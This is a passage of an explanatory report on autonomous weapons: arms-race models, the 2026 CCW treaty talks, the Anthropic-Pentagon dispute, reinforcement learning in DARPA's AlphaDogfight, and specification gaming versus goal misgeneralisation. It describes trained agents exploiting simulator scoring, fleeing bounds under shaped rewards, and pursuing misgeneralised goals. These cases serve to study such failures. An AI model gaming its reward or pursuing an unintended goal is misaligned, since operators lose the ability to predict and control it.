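In the payoff table, racing is a single choice, but a state that races also has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models that decision for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, not weapons. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's system avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other's success.

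In the simplest case, two teams can see each other's capability and one is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. The follower's expected payoff is about *s* − *d* if it overtakes and *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, and the leader has no reason to choose a lower *s* than that. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk drops to 40%.

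Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can raise the danger. They were surprised to find that it also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In the model, a leader cuts corners when it learns that a rival is close behind. Inspectors for a treaty body might therefore do better to report whether a state had tested its drones properly than how good the drones were.

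The model fits weapons only loosely. It assumes a single race with one winner, but drone makers on both sides of a war continually release new versions, and no release ends the race. It also assumes that a disaster would harm everyone equally, while a faulty drone mostly harms whoever is near it.

Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman, Shayne Longpre and Kanaka Rajan argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons create risks even if their AI is not better than people at any particular task. As machines replace soldiers, they argue, fewer of a country's own people die in its wars, so its leaders suffer less political damage for starting one. This reduces domestic opposition to attacking much weaker opponents and makes small clashes between equals more likely, any of which could escalate. The technology's military value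 also encourages an arms race and tempts governments to restrict AI research on national security grounds, which would make it harder for outsiders to examine.

Soldiers can answer warnings about a reckless arms race by pointing out that commanders do not want weapons they cannot rely on. An infantry officer has no use for a drone that might attack his own trench. Armies therefore have reasons to test carefully even without a treaty. In the payoff table, racing alone would be worth much less than 4 if it produced unreliable weapons. If it were worth 2, states would restrain themselves without any inspection.

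The reply is convincing for failures that a commander can see and suffers from, but weaker for others. If a drone without a radio link hits a tractor 20 kilometres behind enemy lines, the unit that launched it may never find out, and the harm falls on the farmer's family. Commanders also expect less of cheap weapons. By CSIS's figures, most hand-flown attack drones in Ukraine missed, so a commander might gladly accept an autonomous drone that failed on half its sorties. And a commander who insists on a high hit rate wants reliability, but might care far less about predictability.

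So the objection weakens the conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues' model, at least for expensive weapons that operate close to friendly troops. It doesn't weaken Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument, because reliable autonomous weapons would make it even easier politically to go to war. But their argument lacks evidence. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on an enormous scale and have both lost very large numbers of soldiers, so machines have not yet replaced people enough to support it.

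### The two-tier approach

States have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention dates from 1980 and is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, most recently in 2003. It works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Its expert group met formally for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. A manufacturer that updates its drone every two weeks would release 26 versions a year. When the final year of talks opened in March 2026, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026).

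Most proposals follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the rest. The ICRC would prohibit those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. It would also confine them to places without civilians and require that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

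Under these rules, an army could send a drone to hunt tanks for twenty minutes in a valley empty of civilians while an operator watched, but it could not send one to hunt infantrymen. Trucks are an awkward case because the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then hand back. The bus is a lawful target during the military journey, but a drone that arrived an hour later would have no way to detect that the soldiers had left. A commandeered delivery truck poses the same problem.

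The ICRC (2022) recommended ruling out weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This ban would bear most directly on systems that learn, but it is hard to apply to them, mainly because "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gives a particular output, so a strict reader could ban every weapon that contains one, while a lenient reader could accept a good test score as explanation enough and ban nothing. Testers would have to decide what counts as sufficient, and it is doubtful how well they can measure predictability.

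### What the experts agreed and what they dropped

By the summer of 2026 the experts' draft contained much of what the ICRC wanted. One paragraph prohibited using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Another called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft also required testing weapons in realistic and varied conditions. In August the ICRC called these provisions essential and urged states to keep them. But it regretted that the draft no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature and did not ban weapons that target people.

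The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several of these provisions had been removed. A few days later, Brazil's delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the text no longer included the references to reliability and predictability found in every previous version, and that its prohibitions were weaker. Delegates from Mexico and Cuba made similar complaints. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. Diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, but her report doesn't connect either country to the wording on predictability.

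Part of the idea survived in the agreed measures, which, according to the chair, rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. This seems weaker than requiring predictability, since a commander can understand in general terms what a drone might do without being able to predict what it will do.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would also have limited learning in the field by restricting the changes that a weapon could make to its own mission parameters. In September 2026, France's delegate listed such limits among the subjects missing from the final report, along with the technical details of testing.

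On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The count comes from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. In 2023, 164 states had backed a resolution that only called for urgent action on the risks, according to Reuters' *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags* (2025). The number of states in favour has hardly changed, but the request is now stronger, though such resolutions do not oblige the CCW to act.

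The Review Conference met in Geneva in the third week of November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 21 November the conference agreed to less than either proposal. Jurist reported that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and will recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it has a text. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

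Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, described the result as a glass half full or half empty. Max Tegmark, who helped launch the 2015 open letter, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force after states adopted it. At that speed, even if a protocol on autonomous weapons were ready by the optimistic date of late 2028, it would not bind the states that had joined it until the second half of 2031.

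### The arguments for and against a treaty

The United States holds that existing law is enough. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that the department had "not been convinced that existing law is insufficient", and added that autonomous weapons might be less dangerous to civilians than conventional ones. It favours something closer to guidelines. In September 2026 the US delegation asked for a mandate of several years, with more meeting days and specialist subgroups. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law, to inform any later instrument and build some confidence in the meantime.

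Part of this argument is persuasive. The group did run out of time on several technical questions, and voluntary exchanges could start at once. But the same delegation said that how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons needed further work. The law could be sufficient even though states still have to work out how it applies. Until they do, a drone maker who wants to know what is allowed will not find an agreed answer.

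Russia's delegation told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that people must control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. This would leave little to verify, since a state that chooses its own form of control can hardly breach it. India's delegate said that rules should not stigmatise the technology or impede legitimate research, and that states face different security conditions. According to Le Poidevin, India and Turkey support the American view of existing law.

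The claim that autonomous weapons would reduce harm could be true in principle. A drone does not panic, and a good camera might recognise a bus that a frightened young soldier would shoot at. The ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation and have not improved outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning about manufacturers' promises, but it concerns new military technology in general. Nobody has published a comparison of civilian deaths per strike for autonomous and piloted drones, so neither side can show that it is right.

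States that want a treaty mostly argue that the technology is advancing quickly and that the law needs to be clearer. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Austria's delegate warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law, and New Zealand's said that a binding instrument would set common standards.

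Singapore shares the treaty supporters' aim, but its delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed outside it. That is a real risk, because the obvious way to avoid a Russian or American veto is to negotiate in another forum. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

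### Directive 3000.09 and the Anthropic dispute

Without a treaty, most of the detailed rules are national. The best-known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. Contrary to common belief, it does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

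US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. If a system's behaviour later changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. This retesting rule is more specific than anything states have agreed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

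The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a weak constraint because the Pentagon wrote it and can rewrite it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the required review by senior officials in cases of urgent military need. The secretary can change the directive, although a 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress when that happens. Foreign governments have no say in these decisions, so the directive gives little reassurance to a rival that distrusts Washington.

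In early 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon that excluded the model's use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but he argued that the most advanced AI models of the time were not reliable enough to run them.

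The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The department argued that the law and the department itself, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that it would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law.

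Within hours of the deadline, rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had also kept a limit on autonomous weapons. But the published wording applied the limit where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and cited the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. That directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement, so OpenAI's limit adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

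The dispute supports the reply that people close to the technology do worry about unreliable weapons. It also shows a limit of that reply, because the supplier that raised the worry lost the customer, at least for a time, and a competitor was ready to replace it. However, Claude is a general-purpose language model, quite unlike the small recognition programs aboard Ukrainian and Russian drones, so a company's refusal to supply it would not stop a workshop from training its own image recogniser with open-source software.

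### Whether a treaty would slow development

A treaty could slow development directly by regulating updates. Suppose it required each new version of the software in the earlier drone example to pass a two-week test before engineers began work on the next. The drone would get 13 updates a year instead of 26, and after a year it would miss 41% of the time instead of 21%. A country at war would notice that difference every day, so it would probably demand an exemption for urgent need or quietly skip the test.

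Supporters of a treaty often cite the ban on blinding lasers. In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had already put one on display that year, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, a purchase the Pentagon cancelled that October. No army has since used blinding lasers on a large scale. The ICRC regards this as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread.

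Protocol IV has no inspection system, yet it has held, probably because blinding lasers add little to what armies can already do. A soldier with a rifle can put the same enemy out of action. In terms of the payoff table, racing alone was probably never worth more than mutual restraint, so the threshold for detection was close to zero. The ban also covered only one use of lasers and did little to slow the technology. Armies went on developing lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and shoot down drones.

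Submarine warfare is a discouraging precedent for regulating weapons. The London Protocol of 1936 required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship had resisted or refused to stop. Britain, the United States, Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union all accepted the rule. But a submarine has no room for a freighter's crew, and surfacing to deal with them exposes it to guns and aircraft that can destroy it. On 3 September 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany had largely abandoned the rule by 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

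The rule failed, even though violations were easy to see, because a submarine that obeyed it lost most of its military value and because the two sides did not stand to lose equally. Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did, so German commanders could prefer a war in which both sides ignored the rule to one in which both obeyed it. This violates the payoff table's assumption that both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The same submarine could also fight lawfully one day and unlawfully the next, depending on its orders, much as a drone can with a change of software.

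Requiring a person to approve every drone attack looks similar to requiring submarines to surface, because a drone that must wait for approval is of little use where jamming cuts the radio link. Countries can also leave an established ban when a threat grows. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian attack, and Le Poidevin mentioned such withdrawals in her report on the autonomous weapons talks.

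A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can foresee would restrict commanders less, since they already have some reason to avoid such weapons. That makes it more like the laser ban, provided that states can agree on what counts as unforeseeable. It would also leave most of the arms race unrestricted. Engineers could keep improving the truck-hunting drone every two weeks, as long as they could show that they still knew what it would do.

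## How reinforcement learning produces tactics nobody programmed

Engineers who train a drone by reinforcement learning mostly have to watch it to find out what it will do, because its tactics aren't hand-written rules that they can read. In the best-documented military example, a program flew a simulated F-16 against an experienced fighter pilot in August 2020. It won every fight, mainly with a head-on gun attack that nobody had programmed and that pilots normally avoid.

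### The training loop

The fights took place in a simulator that divided time into steps of a fiftieth of a second, as Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe. In each step, a program that is learning to fly, which engineers call an agent, goes through the same loop:

1. State: the simulator gives the agent a list of numbers, including the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and how much damage each can still take.
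2. Action: the agent's policy turns those numbers into settings for the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder.
3. Reward: the reward function scores the result. In the simplest version, the score is the damage that the agent has just done to its opponent.
4. Next state: the simulator calculates where both aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later, and the loop starts again.

A fight could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 steps, and most steps earn nothing. A well-timed turn might lead to a shot only ten seconds later. Training therefore aims at the sum of all the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards counting for less:

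*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ³*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

Here *t* is the current step, *r*ₜ is the reward for that step and *r*ₜ₊₁ is the reward for the next one. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose value. The total, *G*ₜ, is called the return. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated fighters. Their stated aim was to find the policy with the highest expected return, which means the highest average return over many fights.

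The discount factor affects how an agent fights. Pope and colleagues, most of whom worked for Lockheed Martin, set it to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 61% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.7%. An agent with that setting has almost no reason to accept a worse position now for a better shot ten seconds later. Lockheed's agent had a second policy that made decisions only ten times a second, so with the same discount factor, a reward ten seconds away counted for 37% of its value.

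At the start of training, the agent flies more or less at random. Its policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. After a batch of fights, the training program checks whether the return that followed each action was higher or lower than expected in that situation. It then makes a policy-gradient update, which slightly adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more likely and the others less likely.

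The program can learn which turns help without working out which one won a particular fight. A pointless wobble just before a kill also gets credit, but over thousands of fights it comes before losses about as often as wins, so the credit cancels out. A turn that helps comes before wins more often than losses, so the program becomes increasingly likely to make it.

Selmonaj and colleagues used a version of reinforcement learning called proximal policy optimisation, which discourages large changes in a single update. Their setting removes the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than 20% in one update. Suppose an agent that meets an opponent head-on holds its course 10% of the time, and this works well. One update might raise the figure to 12%. Ten successive 20% increases would raise it to 62%, and holding course would become the agent's usual tactic without any programmer choosing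 it.

### Self-play

An agent that only ever fights a weak opponent learns to beat that opponent and then stops improving. Self-play solves this by having the agent fight copies of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator, used a self-play system called the Coliseum. The newest version of the agent trains against a store of frozen past versions. Once it wins often enough, the Coliseum adds a frozen copy of it to the store and continues training, so each improvement gives the next version a harder opponent.

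The Coliseum picks skilled opponents more often but still uses weaker ones. An agent that trained only against its latest rival could cycle through strategies without improving overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. It might learn to beat a rival that always turns left, then one that always turns right, and by then have forgotten how to beat the first.

Most teams also use hand-programmed opponents, particularly early on. Selmonaj and colleagues began with targets that hovered, then used targets that moved at random, then scripted fighters. The agents met earlier versions of themselves only in the last two stages.

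### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for the larger programme that later produced the X-62A flights. It chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences (part of Boeing), EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The teams could use any method, and their entries ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. Heron had about 30 employees. One of its engineers, Benjamin Bell, said the company used only reinforcement learning (Aviation Today, 2020).

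Work started in September 2019. According to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's account of the contest, the agents struggled just to fly at the first trial that November, but by the second, in January 2020, pilots thought they saw basic fighter manoeuvres. Because of the pandemic, the final took place online, from 18 to 20 August.

On the first day, the teams flew against five types of opponent from Johns Hopkins, including a "zombie" that behaved like a cruise missile (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*). On the second day they fought one another, and four teams advanced to the semi-finals, where Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2 and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed 16 to 4. Over the whole event, Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

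That afternoon it faced a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger had a virtual-reality headset, a seat and replica controls. The agent won all five fights in a total of about ten minutes, and Banger never scored a hit.

The contest rules did not allow the agents to learn during the event, so Heron's agent was a frozen model. Banger could adapt, and in the last fight he turned hard to get away from the agent's nose, then took the fight down towards 1,000 feet, the height below which the simulator counted an aircraft as lost. This was a clever tactic because in earlier trials Heron's agents had flown below that height in almost half of defensive situations. But Heron had concentrated on fixing this fault before August, and its agent stayed above 1,000 feet and won.

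Accounts differ on how much the agent had practised. Aviation Week credits it with the equivalent of 30 years in the F-16, while *AI Versus Ace*, a short news item, gives 4 billion dogfights and roughly 12 years. The Johns Hopkins report gives no figure. Heron told Aviation Week that the agent had trained on at least 4 billion examples, and Bell said that it set its controls about ten times a second. If each example is one setting of the controls, 4 billion examples amount to 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years.

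The examples can hardly have been whole dogfights, because 4 billion fights in 12 years would last a tenth of a second each. If each fight lasted a minute, the agent would have flown nearly 7 million of them. At a tenth of a second per example, the 30-year figure would require about 9.5 billion examples. "At least" allows for that many, but 12 or 13 years fits the published details better. Even the shorter period is about 111,000 hours, over 50 times Banger's experience, and Heron fitted it into about five weeks of training.

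### Where the head-on attack came from

The agent most often attacked by turning straight towards its opponent at the start of a fight, firing as the two aircraft closed, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. US training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take such head-on shots. In combat, a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may also fly into the wreckage. The Georgia Tech team had interviewed fighter pilots about how to win a dogfight, and the pilots stressed getting behind the opponent and staying there (GTRI, 2020).

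Nobody at Heron needed to program the attack, because the simulator's rules made it effective. Instead of a gun, each aircraft had an invisible cone in front of its nose, reaching one degree to either side. An opponent inside the cone and *d* feet away lost (3,000 − *d*)/2,500 units of health per second, as long as *d* was between 500 and 3,000. The damage rose from 0.2 units a second at 2,500 feet to 1 unit a second at 500 feet.

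This formula depends only on aim and distance, so a hit on an oncoming aircraft counts as much as a hit from behind. Flying at the opponent is also the quickest way to get close. Several of the usual reasons to avoid a head-on approach were absent. The fight ended when either aircraft ran out of health, so there was no wreckage to fly into. The training limits on distance and angle did not apply, and Aviation Week reports that both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger had formed habits over years of following those limits, and said afterwards that the agent could exploit his discomfort at angles outside them.

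A head-on pass is also a contest of aim, which suited a program. Two jets each flying at 400 knots pass through the zone between 3,000 and 500 feet apart in less than two seconds, so a few tenths of a second on target can decide the fight. The simulator gave Heron's agent the exact position and speed of both aircraft, which no real sensor would. Heron also had its agent set the controls about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to use 50. Bell thought the slower rate made its aim smoother. When Heron's and Lockheed's agents were pointing at each other and doing damage, the nose of Lockheed's jet drifted off target for fractions of a second and Heron's did not.

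The designers chose a reward, a simulator, a network and a set of training opponents, and the tactic resulted from all of them together. This makes tactics hard to predict from the design. An engineer could have studied the damage formula for a long time without concluding that the best agent would play chicken, although the reasoning is easy to follow after seeing an agent do it.

Heron's engineers also influenced the result by training the agent against a league of 102 others, which had different rewards, networks and ways of handling the aircraft, to make it robust against any style of opponent. Bell also said that the team wanted a control scheme that could make shots from in front. By the final in August, then, the company knew about the attack and had helped to refine it, although nobody had programmed it.

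### Lockheed's use of pilots' knowledge

Lockheed Martin put much more human knowledge into its reward. Its engineers thought an untrained agent would cause damage too rarely to learn from that alone, so they added smaller rewards and penalties for the steps leading up to it, a technique called reward shaping. They trained three flying policies separately and froze them. A fourth policy then learned to choose which of the three should fly the aircraft at any moment.

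Fighter pilots helped design the reward for the first of these policies, which sought the "control zone", a region behind the opponent where an attacker is hard to dislodge. It gained points for pointing at the opponent from behind and for closing in from there. It lost points for letting the opponent do the same to it, for getting too near and for flying too low. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the results, and the engineers adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied.

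For the other two policies, the engineers replaced the reward for position with a penalty for not pointing at the opponent, whichever way the opponent was facing. Both policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The engineers wanted policies that specialised in shooting, but they did not have to describe a head-on attack to get one. They only had to remove the position reward, which reflected the pilots' preference for attacking from behind.

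In a separate match, Lockheed's complete agent also beat a graduate of the F-16 instructor course 5 to 0. Lockheed's and Heron's agents also differed in their networks, their training opponents and how often they moved the controls, so Lockheed's defeat by Heron does not show that pilots' advice is a handicap. DeMay and colleagues do warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour nobody intended, and that they can stop an agent from finding the best policy because the developer has already supplied part of the answer.

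Reward shaping gives designers some influence over a policy's style, but they still have to watch the trained policy to find out how it behaves. Lockheed's three policies each took up to a month to reach their best performance, which limits how often a team can try a new reward and check the result.

### How one number changes the tactic

Bell explained in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that Heron's agent placed equal weight on damaging its opponent and on avoiding damage itself. If it had a 51% chance of a kill as the two aircraft approached on equal terms, it would attack. This explanation is more useful than commentators' description of the agent as hyperaggressive, which treated aggression as part of its character.

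In a simplified case, an agent controlling an aircraft must choose between attacking and breaking off. Suppose the reward is +1 for a kill, −*L* for losing the aircraft and 0 for breaking off. If the agent's chance of winning is *p*, the average reward for attacking is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Attacking is therefore better than breaking off when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a loss (*L*) | Lowest chance of winning at which attacking pays | Average score for attacking at 51% |
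|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.46 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.02 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.96 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.90 |

With equal weights, *L* is 1, and an attack with a 51% chance of success is only just worth making. Raising *L* to 1.05 would be enough to make the agent break off. A pilot watching would see a reckless opponent turn into a careful one, although the engineers had changed only one number, by 5%.

No pilot could fight as Heron's agent does for a whole career, because someone who accepted ten fights with a 51% chance of winning each would have about one chance in 840 of surviving them all. For a cheap uncrewed aircraft, though, a low value of *L* might be sensible. If the enemy's fighter is worth ten times as much as the drone, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 9%. Bell said that Heron could make the agent put its own safety first, which might make pilots more comfortable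 flying beside it, but he added that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

The attack threshold also depends on the value of breaking off. The table sets this at 0, but a fighter that breaks off may come back in a better position. If that second chance is worth 0.2, and *L* is 1, the agent should attack only when its chance of success is above 60%. If the second chance comes ten seconds later, and the agent makes ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted value is only 0.07, and the threshold falls to about 54%. An engineer who chose that discount factor to make training run smoothly would therefore also have made the aircraft more willing to attack.

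Each training update makes attacks that score badly on average less likely, so the agent ends up behaving roughly as if it had done this calculation, although it never does. How close it comes depends on how often each situation came up in training and on whether the simulator's odds match those in real flight.

Choosing *L* is partly a military decision. A commander defending a city might accept losses that would be absurd on a routine patrol. Engineers who set a single value months earlier make part of that decision for the commander, possibly without either side noticing.

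### Surprising the enemy and surprising the operator

Armies like to surprise the enemy, because a tactic the enemy has never seen may win a battle before they work out a response. But it is harmful for a weapon to surprise the people who launched it, because they have planned for it to do something else.

Wood and colleagues argue that systems that learn from millions of simulated games can discover strategies people would never consider, and that this same ability may make them unexplainable and unpredictable. This seems right as a warning, but AlphaDogfight is a good counterexample to a stronger conclusion people sometimes draw from such arguments, that a system able to surprise the enemy must also surprise its own side.

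By the last day of the contest, anyone who had watched the earlier fights knew that Heron's agent would fly straight at the enemy and turn away at 100 feet. An operator could have told a human wingman this so that the wingman could keep clear. The manoeuvre would still have been a useful surprise against an enemy who had not seen the recordings. If nobody had briefed the wingman, however, it would have surprised the wingman too, with harmful results.

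Banger had seen the earlier fights too, and still lost. The attack evidently did not need surprise, at least in this simulator, where better aim was enough. This should somewhat reassure anyone who worries that thorough testing would make a learned tactic worthless by letting more people see it.

An army can also use a new tactic without putting the learned policy into a weapon. Wood and colleagues describe Gamebreaker, a DARPA programme launched in 2020 that used AI systems to look for imbalances in commercial war games such as StarCraft II, in the hope of discovering strategies that commanders had overlooked. If an AI system finds a good flanking move in a simulator, officers can study it and teach it to human crews, who will understand what they are doing even though it may surprise the enemy.

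Welcome and unwelcome surprises come from the same process. Training makes any behaviour that increases the score more likely, and people judge the results only afterwards. Eric Squires, one of the leaders of the Georgia Tech team, called it a pleasant surprise that the team's agent learned behaviour nobody had taught it. Heron's agents, in the same contest, learned to fight well but also flew through the floor. Heron noticed the problem and had seven months between the January trial and the final to work on it. Engineers have a similar interval to find unwelcome behaviour if a model stops learning before it is deployed, but much less time if it keeps learning in the field.

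Training can also produce harmful surprises without any useful ones, as in the 2025 experiments by Selmonaj and colleagues, which simulated combat in two dimensions between teams with two types of fighter aircraft. When the researchers added a further penalty for hitting friendly aircraft, the agents hit them less often but also became more cautious in general, so more fights ended in a draw.

In another test, the agents had to escape their opponents. The researchers added a reward of 0.1 for every step in which an agent was both fast and far from its opponents. The agents then flew out of the permitted area more often, which the simulator counted as losing the aircraft. The penalty for leaving was 5, so an agent could offset it with 50 rewarded steps out of a possible 300. The researchers concluded that small steady rewards had made the large penalties less effective, and their best escape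 policy used no positive rewards.

Both results show that a change meant to fix one behaviour can alter another, though neither is a brilliant new tactic, and a careful reader of the reward function might have predicted the second. This matters if an army retrains a weapon every two weeks, because a new penalty for attacking ambulances, for example, might also make the weapon hesitate to attack trucks.

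There is less evidence about swarms. Wood and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when many drones learn to act together, because a swarm's behaviour may be alien to human reasoning. This is plausible, since each drone's best action depends on what the others do, but they argue it in general terms, without an experiment comparing how well people predict a swarm and a single drone. They mention GhostPlay, a project with German military backing that uses reinforcement learning to simulate drone swarms attacking air defences.

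An operator who knows an agent's tactics still may not be able to predict how a particular fight will end. Pope and colleagues found that an agent that had stopped learning could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The outputs differed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently, but the differences built up 50 times a second until the aircraft were in different places. The engineers reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

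### How much of this is in service

Most autonomous weapons in use today show no sign of having learned their tactics this way. Wood and colleagues find that the great majority fill narrow roles. Their examples are the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars; the Brimstone anti-tank missile; and an American anti-ship missile that can pick a particular ship out of a group. People set the limits of each attack in advance, and the weapon makes the final choice of target. From what investigators have described, the autonomous drones in Ukraine rely on image recognition.

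Wood and colleagues do not estimate what share of weapons in service use reinforcement learning. The only weapon controller they report as using it is Helsing's Centaur, which has flown in tests with a pilot on board. Their other examples, such as GhostPlay, run in simulators. Armed forces keep many details secret, so more weapons may use it, but on the public evidence the share is very small.

This is most likely to change first in fighter aircraft, because dogfights suit the method unusually well. The physics of flight is well understood, a simulator can run far faster than real time, and the winner is easy to score. Hunting for a truck in a town has none of these advantages, because a simulator would need to include everyone who might be on the street, and a designer would have to assign each of them a numerical value.

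## When a system learns a different goal from the one intended

To train a drone that hunts trucks, engineers have to turn "destroy enemy trucks" into a numerical score, and the drone can end up doing something else for two reasons. One is specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flaw in the score to earn points in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the score is correct but the system has learned to pursue something that coincided with success in training, such as a place or a colour. It keeps pursuing that thing competently even when doing so no longer leads to success.

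Engineers can tell the failures apart by working out the score a system earns while it misbehaves. A system that games its specification scores well, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that one with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. The distinction matters for repairs, because a better reward function can fix specification gaming but not a failure in which the reward function was already correct.

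In this section, "goal" only describes a system's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure without assuming that a system represents a goal internally or desires anything.

### Errors in the score and the simulator

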